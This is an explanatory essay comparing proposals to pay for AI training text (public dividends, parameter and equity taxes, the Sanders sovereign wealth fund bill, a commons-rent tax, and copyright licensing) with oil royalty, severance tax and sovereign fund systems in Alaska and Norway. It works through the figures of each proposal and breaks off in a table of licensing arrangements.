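# Paying for the writing that AI learns from, and the comparison with oil and mining royalties

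## How AI learns from text, and how oil and mining royalties work

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their abilities from text: books, news, encyclopaedias, computer code, scientific papers and many forum posts. The companies that develop them took most of this text from the open web without paying for it. Writers, publishers, economists, lawyers and the companies themselves now disagree about whether anyone should be paid and, if so, who. Some supporters of payment compare text with oil, because governments have long charged companies for extracting valuable resources from the ground. To judge that comparison, readers need a rough idea of how training works and a fairly exact one of how oil money reaches the public.

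### Training on text

Developers download billions of web pages, or start from an archive that someone else has gathered, and add books, code and any material they have bought. They remove spam and duplicates. Software then splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens.

The model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that start out more or less random. During training, the function takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "the tanker was carrying crude" and the next word in the original is "oil". If the model gave "oil" a probability of *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls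 towards zero. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. The process then repeats with the next stretch. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, which turns out to require a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Developers then train it further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers.

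The novel is still intact after training, and other developers can train on it too. Economists call such a good nonrival. The developer did make a copy of the novel, and most of the copyright lawsuits are about that copying. Training alters the numbers that make up the model rather than storing the novel as a file, but the model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that appeared many times in the training data.

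### Whose text it is

The word "text" covers material with very different owners, and people on all sides of the debate run them together.

The most obvious case is professional work under copyright, such as novels, journalism, textbooks and journal articles, and a market for it already exists. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects public reports of deals from 2020 to 2025. The newspaper group News Corp gets more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, and the publisher HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. Far more professional writing went into models without any contract. Developers in the United States defend that use under fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission or payment.

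Ordinary posts are under copyright too. In nearly every country, copyright arises as soon as someone writes down something original, without registration or notice. Someone who writes a long answer on a programming forum owns it just as a novelist owns a novel, though they will probably never sell it.

Public-domain text has no owner, because its copyright ran out or never existed. In the United States in 2026, this includes anything published before 1931 and nearly everything that federal employees write as part of their jobs. It is easy to confuse with text that anyone can read online but that may still be under copyright. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages widely used in training collections, as an "open commons", but most of its pages still belong to somebody.

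Platforms also sell text, most of it written by other people. Reddit's users grant it broad rights to their posts when they accept its terms of service, and it sells Google access to those posts for $60 million a year. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 paid the people who had made the material. In the other 17, the intermediary kept the money, and those who got no share include News Corp's journalists and the researchers who write for the academic publisher Wiley. Journalists at *Le Monde* do get a quarter of the revenue their paper earns from such deals, because their union pressed for it. The sample excludes unannounced deals, so the true proportion could differ.

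An argument for paying a living novelist does not apply to Jane Austen's novels, and a fee paid to Reddit may never reach the people who posted there.

### One barrel of oil

Landowners and governments have several ways of taking a share of the value of a barrel of oil, and numbers make them easier to tell apart. In *Order of Operations Presentation*, Stickel (2026), chief economist at Alaska's revenue department, worked through some hypothetical producers for a state Senate committee. His low-cost producer sells a barrel for $62. Getting it to market costs $10.07, leaving $51.93 at the wellhead. Producing it costs another $18.79, leaving $33.14.

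A **royalty** is the share of gross value that the owner of oil in the ground keeps in return for letting a company extract it. In Alaska it is usually 12.5 or 16.67 per cent. At 12.5 per cent of the wellhead value, the owner of this barrel gets $6.49, whatever the company spent on drilling.

A **severance tax** is what a government charges when someone takes ("severs") a resource from the ground, whoever owns the resource. In its simplest form, it is also a percentage of gross value. Alaska has a minimum severance tax of 4 per cent of gross value, which is $2.08 on the same barrel.

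A **tax on rent** falls only on what remains after costs. Economic rent is income from an input beyond what is needed to bring it into use, and this barrel carries plenty of it, since the company would have pumped it for much less than $62. The rate can therefore be very high without making a profitable barrel unprofitable. Norway's is 78 per cent, which here would bring the state $25.85 and leave the company $7.29. (Strictly, part of the $33.14 repays investors for waiting and for risk, and so is not rent. Norway deals with most of this by letting companies deduct investment at once from the larger of its two taxes.)

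With a **state shareholding**, the government owns a share of the field, pays the same share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. A 30 per cent stake would yield $9.94.

Stickel's high-cost producer spends $51.93 to produce a barrel, which is the whole of its wellhead value. Here are both barrels, with each charge taken alone:

| Charge | Falls on | Low-cost barrel | High-cost barrel |
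|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty, 12.5% | wellhead value | $6.49 | $6.49 |
| Severance tax, 4% | wellhead value | $2.08 | $2.08 |
| Rent tax, 78% | value after costs | $25.85 | $0 |
| State shareholding, 30% | value after costs | $9.94 | $0 |

A royalty or a simple severance tax raises money from every barrel produced, but it can make some barrels unprofitable, and the company may leave those in the ground. A rent tax or a public shareholding does not discourage the company from producing a barrel that only breaks even, but the public earns nothing from that barrel. With a shareholding, the government also loses money if it has paid for its share of a bad field.

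Real systems mix these methods. Alaska's severance tax, which the state calls its production tax, is 35 per cent of the value after costs, with a floor of 4 per cent of gross value. On the low-cost barrel, 35 per cent is $11.60, and a credit of $8 a barrel cuts that to $3.60, which is still above the floor. Stickel told the senators that the tax was among the most complex in the world.

The table leaves out the difference that matters most for text, which is that a royalty presupposes an owner and a severance tax does not. In Alaska, Stickel lists the state, the federal government and private parties as possible owners. In much of the United States, the minerals and the land above them have different owners because earlier sales have split most mineral rights from the surface, as Kent explains in *State and Local Ad Valorem Taxation of Mineral Interests* (2016). A severance tax rests on the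 government's power to tax, which Alaska uses even on oil it does not own. As part of its production tax, the state takes 5 per cent of the value of private landowners' oil royalties, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Fall 2025 Forecast Presentation* (2026). Anyone who proposes a royalty on text therefore has to say who owns the text. A severance tax avoids that question but requires a definition of what counts as extracting text.

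A **sovereign wealth fund** is a state-owned fund that can invest the money raised by any of the four charges. Oil runs out, but a government that invests the proceeds in shares and bonds instead of spending them still has an income when the wells are dry, as long as it doesn't spend the capital.

### Alaska

Americans usually cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as their example, largely because it pays residents a dividend. The 2026 dividend is $1,200 for each eligible resident, including a one-off $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026.

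The Alaska Permanent Fund receives at least 25 per cent of the state's mineral lease rentals, royalties, proceeds from selling royalty oil, federal mineral revenue-sharing payments and bonuses, which companies pay up front for a lease. Voters added this rule to the state constitution in 1976 as Article IX, section 15, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* reproduces the clause. A later statute raised the share to 50 per cent for leases that date from after 1979. The clause does not list severance tax, but popular accounts often get the fund's source of income wrong. Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer who argued in a Bloomberg Tax column for a levy on AI models, wrote that the fund "is funded through a severance tax on oil revenue".

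Alaska's production tax is not dedicated to the Permanent Fund. The state constitution forbids earmarking tax proceeds for a special purpose. Voters added an exception for the fund in 1976, according to an Alaska Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, but it covers only the revenue listed in section 15, which does not include production tax. In the 2025 fiscal year the state collected $642 million in production tax, and the Alaska Department of Revenue counted $635 million of it as general revenue, available for any purpose. Royalties brought in $1,505 million, more than twice as much. The legislature may deposit extra general revenue in the fund, which could include some tax money, but it is not required to.

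Alaska receives the money for its fund mainly as a landowner, along with a share of federal lease revenue. The fund is therefore a precedent for text only if the public owns text in some comparable sense. North Dakota would have been a closer American match for Leahey's levy, since its Legacy Fund receives 30 per cent of the state's oil and gas tax revenue.

The dividend also distributes royalties only indirectly. They go into the fund's principal, which the state may not spend. Each year the legislature may draw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, taken from past earnings, and it divides the money between public services and the dividend. How much goes to the dividend is a political choice. It fell from $1,702 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025, although the fund had not shrunk. The legislature fixed the $1,000 payment in a bill, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department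 of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025), and more than 600,000 people were eligible for it.

### Norway

Norway also starts from public ownership. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said in the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026), "The petroleum resources belong to the Norwegian people." But Norway no longer charges royalties, and instead takes its share through taxes on profit and through ownership of the business.

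The 78 per cent rate combines two taxes, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. On 100 kroner of profit, an oil company first pays the ordinary company tax of 22 per cent. It then pays a special petroleum tax of 71.8 per cent on the remaining 78 kroner, which is 56 kroner and brings the total to 78. For the special tax, companies deduct investments in full in the year they make them, and the state refunds the tax value of any loss the following year. In effect, the state bears most of the cost of a failed well and takes most of the gain from a good one.

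The Norwegian state also has large ownership stakes. It has direct stakes in oil and gas fields, equivalent to about 30 per cent of the country's reserves according to Petoro, the state company that manages them, and it owns 67 per cent of Equinor, the biggest producer. Official estimates for 2025 in Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* put the state's petroleum income at 656 billion kroner, including 373 billion from tax, 239 billion from the direct stakes and 35 billion from Equinor dividends. Over 40 per cent of the income therefore came from ownership.

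The government pays all of this into the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). It is about 25 times the size of Alaska's fund. Norwegians do not receive cheques from the fund. The government moves money from it into the national budget, under a rule meant to leave the capital untouched.

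Both funds now grow mainly through their investments. In the year to June 2026, Alaska's fund took in $535 million in mineral royalties and made $10.1 billion in net income, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Norway's fund received 89 billion kroner from the state, after costs, and earned 1,753 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. A fund started today with a modest levy on oil or anything else would take decades to look like either of them.

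### Three views of what developers owe

Some people regard published writing as a common resource and think AI developers owe the public a share of what they make from it, through a fee, a tax or a stake in their companies. Others think developers owe the particular authors and publishers whose work they copied, and should pay them through licences. A third group thinks developers owe nothing for past public writing, because its authors had already released it for anyone to read and learn from.

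## The view that the public is owed a share

Supporters of collective payment start from how developers gathered their training text. A large model learns from far more text than any author, publisher or platform could supply, so developers took it from almost everyone who had put any online. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, described the knowledge, creativity and labour behind AI as "a public resource far more valuable than oil" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* article from June 2026. Three years earlier, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argued in *The AI Dividend*, a piece for American readers on Schneier on Security, that AI companies "would have nothing to sell" without the public's writing and photographs.

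The usual remedy for taking something valuable is to pay the person who made it, but nobody can work out what an AI developer should pay each writer. If a developer deleted one answer about the Python programming language from a forum and trained the model again, no test would detect the difference. The same is true of nearly every answer on the forum, yet a model trained without any of them would probably be worse at Python. Paying writers for what each answer adds would therefore give each of them almost nothing, although the answers together are worth a good deal.

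Finding the writers would be no easier. Sarah Polcz, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, described a "massive missing author problem" in an interview for Tax Notes' *Taxing Generative AI*. The people whose text went into models include anyone with a blog or Reddit account, and hardly any have registered a copyright. The Bloomberg Tax column *We Need a ChatGPT Tax to Compensate Society for AI’s Blunders* (2023) concluded that only a tax could recover the value of work whose creators nobody can identify.

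Several supporters would divide the money equally among everyone. Raghavan and Schneier favor this on practical grounds, because if the fund paid by the word, people would write "endless drivel" to collect more, or get an AI to write it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue from principle in *Sharing the Algorithm*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law*. They write that developers harvested conversations, faces and voices as well as books, and that people "hold equal claims" on these features of personhood. On this reasoning, someone who has never published anything still has a share.

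The argument shows that text is indispensable, but not how much of a model's value the public is owed for it. Developers also need chips, electricity and engineers to build a model. The whole value would disappear without any one of these inputs, but it cannot all belong to each of them. Chip makers can refuse to sell, so they settle their share by bargaining. Most writers never had the chance to refuse, so most text has no price, and anyone who proposes a charge has to choose the rate on other grounds. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent (2026), who has a proposal of his own, acknowledges that "we just need to pick some number."

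It is also unclear which public is owed a share. English-language text comes from many countries, and a good part of it was written by people who have died, but most of the proposals would pay Americans. Raghavan and Schneier answer that any country could charge its own fee on AI used within its borders, as European countries charge value added tax on American services. Each country's revenue would then depend on how much AI it uses, so a country whose people wrote a great deal but buy few AI services would collect very little. For this reason, Vincent finds a single global fund "morally attractive", but thinks a federation of national funds is more likely.

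Leahey also answers the objection that AI companies already pay tax like everybody else. Microsoft paid ordinary tax on its profits from Windows, he writes, but Windows did not draw on the works of Stephen King and millions of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He therefore thinks Google owes society more for Gemini than Microsoft did for Windows.

Five proposals turn the argument into an actual charge:

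| Proposal | Who pays | On what | Rate | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dividend (2023) | Large AI companies | Each word or image generated for US use | $0.001 a word | Every US resident, equally |
| Parameter tax (2024) | Businesses earning money from AI models | Each parameter | Millionths or billionths of a penny | A US sovereign wealth fund |
| Equity tax | Generative AI companies | Their own shares, once | Left open; 10% as an example | A public fund |
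| Sanders bill (2026) | AI businesses with receipts above $200 million | Their own shares, once | 50% | A federal fund for payments and services |
| Commons-rent tax (2026) | Companies profiting from capable models | Rent presumed to come from common data | Left open | National funds, or one global fund |

### Charging by volume

The AI Dividend is the simplest of the five. Large companies would pay a tenth of a cent for each word their systems generated, and a similar fee for images. The US Commerce Department would pool the money and send all of it out in equal payments every few months. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. Raghavan and Schneier took the idea from Alaska, whose fund, unlike theirs, keeps its royalties invested.

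The proposed fee of a tenth of a cent per word, which its supporters call small, comes to about $750 per million tokens, since a million tokens are about 750,000 words. In July 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, its best model at the time, and $2 for the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fee would have been more than 12 times the first price and 375 times the second. Prices then fell, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens, so the fee would have been 75 times the price. For someone with a $20 monthly subscription, the fees would have used up the whole payment after 20,000 words.

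The expected payout has the same problem. Raghavan and Schneier thought the fees would bring each person "a couple hundred dollars" a year. At a tenth of a cent a word, paying each resident $200 would require 200,000 generated words per resident, or about 550 a day. For 335 million people, that is 67 trillion words and $67 billion in fees. At GPT-4's price, the same words would have sold for about $5.4 billion. No company could pay those fees without raising its prices many times over, and people would then generate far fewer words.

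The mistake is in the rate, which could easily be replaced with a percentage of sales. The payment would then fall as prices fell, and nobody would have to count words, which has become harder since 2023 because models now generate long reasoning that customers never see. But a percentage raises much less. At 5 per cent, those $5.4 billion of sales would have yielded about $270 million, or 80 cents a person. A dividend of hundreds of dollars would require either a far larger industry or a far larger share of its sales.

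In return for the fee, companies would get a statutory licence to train on "public data" (Raghavan and Schneier call it a compulsory licence). Forum users would give up very little, because nobody was going to buy their posts, but novelists might give up a lot. Raghavan and Schneier do not define public data, and if it includes books under copyright, novelists would lose the right to refuse or to set a price. They would get the same payment as someone who has never written anything, whereas HarperCollins's licence brings an author $2,500 a title. Ordinary copyright law would still apply to a model that reproduced protected passages in its output.

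Leahey would also charge by quantity, but he would tax the model's parameters instead of its output. He likens a parameter to a barrel of oil because each parameter represents some human knowledge that the developer has extracted. The revenue would go into a US sovereign wealth fund, which he expects to be much smaller than Norway's or even Alaska's, and which might pay for programs such as broadband subsidies.

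His figures are inconsistent. He suggests starting at millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model. The charge on a model with a trillion parameters would be $10,000 at a millionth of a penny and $10 at a billionth. Raising $10 million from that model would require a thousandth of a penny per parameter, and raising $100 million would require a hundredth.

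Congress could set a higher rate. The worse problem is that the number of parameters has little to do with how much text a developer used. Developers choose the number before training starts, and training doesn't change it. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in three sizes, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each on more than 15 trillion tokens. The largest would owe about 50 times as much tax as the smallest for the same amount of text. A developer could also cut its tax by building a smaller model and training it on more text, even though the tax is meant to charge for the use of text.

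### Taking shares

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a tax law professor at George Washington University, and Polcz propose a tax that doesn't require counting anything. A generative AI company would give a fraction of its shares to a public fund once, and again only when it issued new shares. They leave the rate to legislators. On the Tax Notes podcast, Bearer-Friend used 10 per cent as a hypothetical and said the stake should not give the public control of the company.

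They have practical reasons for preferring shares to cash. Technology companies often lose money for years while they grow, and they pay no income tax until they make a profit. By the time Amazon and Facebook owed much tax, Bearer-Friend said, they were already "huge corporate behemoths". Taxes on wealth usually require the government to value what it taxes, but it can take a tenth of a company's shares without knowing what they are worth. Companies also issue shares routinely and keep exact records of who holds them. If a company has several classes of share, the government could take the same fraction of each, or it could require the company to put its AI business into a subsidiary and take shares in that.

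The two professors count the votes that come with shares as an advantage, because they want the public to have some influence over, for instance, how companies deal with bias in their models. Their article sets out four harms that public ownership would address: unauthorised copying, lost jobs, discrimination by algorithms and the concentration of wealth. Only the copying depends on where the training data came from. A company that had licensed every word would still have to hand over its shares, so the proposal does not depend on the claim about text and cannot be read as a price for text.

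On 18 June 2026, Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which builds on Polcz and Bearer-Friend's work. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they say the bill "took up our AI equity tax framework". TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai* (2026) records that Sanders had cited their proposal in his *New York Times* article. His version is five times the size of Bearer-Friend's example and would give the government real control.

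Sanders's proposed tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. That includes receipts from data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as the sale of models, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, after which the two parts could not own shares in each other, lend to each other or share directors. A company that failed to hand over its shares would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, the government would also take half of any shares a company issued later, including those it gave to employees.

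The bill covers far more companies than the argument about text can justify. Sanders says the public should own half of these companies because "the collective knowledge of humanity" went into AI. That reason supports a claim on OpenAI or Google, but a weaker one on a business that builds data centres and has never trained a model, though such a business earns more because models exist. Axios expects the bill to reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX.

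*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, values the fund at current share prices, which implies that the companies together are worth about $14 trillion. A 5 per cent annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million residents. The bill would let Congress divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing, so the direct payments could be smaller.

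It is also doubtful that the money would exist. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expects to make the payments from company dividends while conceding that many AI companies are not profitable. Because companies pay dividends to all shareholders alike, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5 per cent of their value, for the public's half to receive $350 billion. Most large technology companies that pay dividends pay less than 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, each resident would get about $200.

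The ban on selling would also prevent the fund from diversifying. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world so that the country does not depend on oil, but Sanders's fund could only ever hold AI companies. If their share prices fell, the fund would shrink, and so would the payments. His office says that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is true in the sense that the government would have put no money in.

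Norway also pays for its stakes in oil fields by bearing its share of the costs. Under the Sanders bill, the government would take half of each company without paying, leaving the existing owners with the other half. A company that did this by issuing new shares would have to double its number of shares. Axios points out that the existing owners include public pension funds and the managers of ordinary Americans' retirement accounts, so part of the transfer would come from the public itself. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue in court that such a tax is an unconstitutional taking of property.

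Sanders wants the government to have influence over the companies as well as money from them. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the government's shares. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job loss.

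The two purposes conflict. The public's payments would come from AI profits, and some of those profits would come from replacing workers, so a commission that blocked a product to save jobs would cut everyone's payment, and voters would notice. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute whom Leddy quotes, thinks the government could not stay neutral towards companies it partly owned, since it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". Bearer-Friend and Polcz's smaller stake would reduce this problem but not remove it, and they acknowledge the risk of corruption.

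BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless Congress acts first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

The idea behind it is more popular than that record suggests. Seventy per cent of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a sovereign wealth fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). President Trump has also talked of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) notes that the Trump administration already holds stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing companies.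 It acquired these in individual deals unrelated to training data.

### Taxing the part that came from the commons

Vincent's tax is the only one of the five that would fall as a company licensed more of its training data. He published the proposal in June 2026, between Sanders's article and the text of the bill, to address a problem he had worked on for seven years.

In 2019 Vincent, Yichun Li, Renee Zha and Brent Hecht wrote a paper on "data dividends", payments that would share AI profits with the people whose data helped produce them. They laid out the design choices and simulated possible payments. A second report followed in 2021, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was discussing a data dividend for the state. Vincent and his colleagues suggested starting with a tax on companies' dependence on data and spending the proceeds on public goods. They advised against individual cheques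 for past use, because nobody could value one person's data well enough.

To measure dependence, the 2021 report proposed counting users, since a company with many users probably gets a lot of value from what they do. That works better for a social network than for an AI developer, which can collect the writing of people who have never used its products. So in 2026 Vincent replaced the number of users with the capability of the model. He reasons that every route to a powerful model has so far needed enormous amounts of data, including the routes that rely on synthetic data (text that another model generated). If a model is very capable and makes money, he argues, the tax authority should presume that a good part of the value came from common data. He counts Wikipedia, public-domain works, web archives, open-source code and the traces people leave by clicking and posting as common data.

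The company can then rebut the presumption. In Vincent's example, a company earns $10 billion a year in rent from a capable system, and the authority presumes that 50 per cent of it, or $5 billion, came from the commons. The company shows that half of the data behind the model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise governed sources, which leaves $2.5 billion to tax.

The $2.5 billion is the amount taxed, not the tax itself, and the example doesn't include a tax rate. At Norway's rate of 78 per cent, the company's tax would fall from $3.9 billion to $1.95 billion. The company could therefore spend up to another $1.95 billion a year on licences that earned the reduction without being worse off. That is 39 times what News Corp gets from OpenAI in an average year. The tax would raise money for the public and also push developers to buy text, but the more text they bought, the less money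 it would raise. Vincent would accept either result, because he wants companies to pay into public funds or to get their data through markets in which the people who made it have enough collective bargaining power to be paid.

A company claiming the reduction would have to list its data sources and show how it acquired each one, with proof such as a contract. It would also have to show how much of each source it had used and at what stage of training, and run experiments to test whether the licensed data had made a difference, for example by comparing the model with a version trained without it. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and the tax authority would set the rules. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the model and data that produced it, so a company could not avoid them by training one model on text written by another.

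Vincent acknowledges that measuring capability is hard, that companies might capture the auditors, and that capable models might one day need less human data. Two more problems arise from points he discusses only briefly.

One question is what counts as fair acquisition. Google's deal with Reddit is a real contract with provenance that anyone could check. If it lowered Google's tax, money that would have gone to the public would go to Reddit's shareholders instead, and the people who wrote the posts would still get nothing. Vincent would prefer the sellers to be data unions and trusts that act for contributors. The rules would have to favour those explicitly, or the cheapest way to avoid the tax would be to pay platforms.

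The other problem is that a tax on rent would collect nothing from an AI company that only broke even, just as it would collect nothing from the high-cost barrel in Alaska. According to Zuckerman, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on computers and the energy to run them. Their taxable rent depends on how quickly they can deduct that spending. If they could deduct it at once, as Norwegian oil companies can, they might owe nothing for years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want to avoid this delay by taking shares, since a share in a company that is losing money today still carries a claim on its later profits.

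### Payment for text and payment for lost jobs

Sanders writes that some of the leading AI companies have endorsed his idea, and he cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. All three have supported paying the public in some form, but they give jobs and growth as their reasons.

Musk said that government cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, and that taxes on "relevant companies" could help to pay for it. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. The Decoder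 lists the fund alongside higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the reasoning behind such a fund is that as machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, so people who live on wages need to own some of the machines.

A fund based on this reasoning can look identical to one that pays for training data, since both hold AI shares and pay the public, but the reason for the fund affects which developers should pay. A developer that licenses all its training text and sells a system that replaces 50,000 call-centre workers should pay a great deal if the public's claim comes from lost jobs, but has already paid if the claim comes from unpaid text. A developer that trains on the whole public web and sells a model for deciphering damaged manuscripts, which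 puts nobody out of work, would face the full claim for text and none for jobs.

The two claims would also fail for different reasons. If AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, OpenAI's argument would be much weaker, but Raghavan and Schneier's would be unaffected. A court ruling that developers were free to train on public text would damage Raghavan and Schneier's claim but not OpenAI's. The claims also suggest different recipients, because compensation for lost work should go mostly to people who have lost work, whereas an equal dividend goes mostly to people who have not.

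Sanders uses both arguments, as do Bearer-Friend and Polcz. That makes political sense, since a voter needs to accept only one of them to support a fund. But it also makes support for a fund, including the 70 per cent in Fortune's report, poor evidence that people think developers owe anything for text.

Anthropic has gone further than proposing a fund for governments to set up. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), it commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example is workers whom AI has harmed. It says it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing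 the effects on employment. Anthropic justifies the fund by its mission as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.

Anthropic says that about 20 per cent of its shares, including earlier pledges, would go to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is twice Bearer-Friend's hypothetical rate, but the public would have no claim on any of it. Anthropic wholly owns the company that serves as the fund, and three days after the announcement it had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want public funds partly as insurance, because a government that shares in their profits has less reason to regulate them and more reason to protect them from Chinese competitors.

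People who think AI companies should be generous can welcome Anthropic's fund as it stands, but those who think the companies owe the public for its writing cannot treat it as payment, because Anthropic decides how much to pay and to whom. In Alaska, by contrast, the state constitution sets the minimum share of oil royalties that goes into the state's fund, and only the voters can change it.

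## The view that authors are owed payment under licence

Authors and publishers who want payment base their claim on particular books and articles rather than on text as a whole. Each has a writer, copyright lets the writer or publisher decide who may copy it, and AI developers copied it without asking. The Authors Guild (2025), an American writers' organisation, told the White House science office that text is one of the main ingredients of AI products. It argued that authors and other creators, out of all the industry's suppliers, should not have to "subsidize AI companies".

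Supporters of a public fund are troubled that one person's writing makes no detectable difference to a model. Supporters of licensing respond by comparing writers with other suppliers. One kilowatt-hour of electricity makes no detectable difference either, but developers pay for every kilowatt-hour because the power company can cut off customers who don't. On this view, most writers earn nothing from AI because they never had the chance to refuse, and the remedy is to give them that chance.

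Licensing would pay different people than a public fund would. The money would go to those who wrote the text or hold the rights to it, and someone who has never published anything would get none. Foreign authors would have the same claim as local ones, because copyright treaties require most countries to protect foreign works as they protect their own. Authors would also keep control over how AI uses their work. The Guild objects to the lack of payment, but it objects even more to the lack of control. The AI Dividend would not give authors that control, since it would let companies train on public data with or without the writer's consent.

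Most supporters believe that copyright law already requires a licence for training, a question American courts have not settled. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, by Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting, instead proposes a new "learnright" that would give copyright holders the exclusive power to license AI training on their work. The three propose it because AI systems process text much faster and more cheaply than people do.

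### A publisher and a blogger

An AI developer's text comes from millions of writers. Copyright lawyers have four main ways of dealing with this, and they treat large and small rights holders very differently. A large rights holder might be a publisher with 2,000 books of 90,000 words each, and a small one might be a blogger who has written 300,000 words about repairing bicycles.

In a **direct deal**, the developer and the rights holder negotiate a contract. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, the publisher would get $10 million and pass half to its authors. At the same price per word, the blogger's posts would be worth almost $17,000, but she would never receive that money, because the developer would have to find her, check that she wrote the posts and agree terms, all for text that its model does not need.

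With a **voluntary collective licence**, rights holders authorise a collecting society to license their works together. The society negotiates one fee, deducts its costs and divides the rest under its own rules. Suppose a developer pays the society $50 million a year, about what News Corp gets from OpenAI on average. The society keeps 10 per cent and divides the rest by word count. If its members have written 100 billion words, or roughly 1.1 million books, the publisher gets $81,000, again to split with its authors. The blogger gets $135 if she has joined.

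Under an **extended collective licence**, once a society represents a substantial number of the rights holders in a category, the law applies its licence to the others too, as Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and the copyright lawyer Erin Finlay explain in *Collective Management* (2026). Non-members can usually opt out. The Nordic countries developed the system in the 1960s so that broadcasters would not have to trace every author. If the licence covered a trillion words for the same fee, the publisher's share would fall to $8,100 and the blogger's to $13.50, which she would have to claim.

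The blogger might not qualify even for that, because a society of book publishers does not represent bloggers. The law could extend a licence to her only if a good number of bloggers had already joined a society of their own.

Under a **statutory licence**, legislators grant the permission themselves and an authority sets the fee, so neither the publisher nor the blogger can refuse. Such a licence could cover everything a developer uses. If it covered the 15 trillion tokens (about 11 trillion words) used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the same $50 million would pay the publisher $720 and the blogger $1.20.

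| Arrangement | Who gives permission | Words sharing the fee | Publisher | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deal | The rights holder | Only the seller's | $10 million | Nothing |
| Voluntary collective licence | The society, for its members | 100 billion | $81,000 | $135 if she joins |
| Extended collective licence | The society, for everyone who has not opted out | 1 trillion | $8,100 | $13.50 if she claims it |
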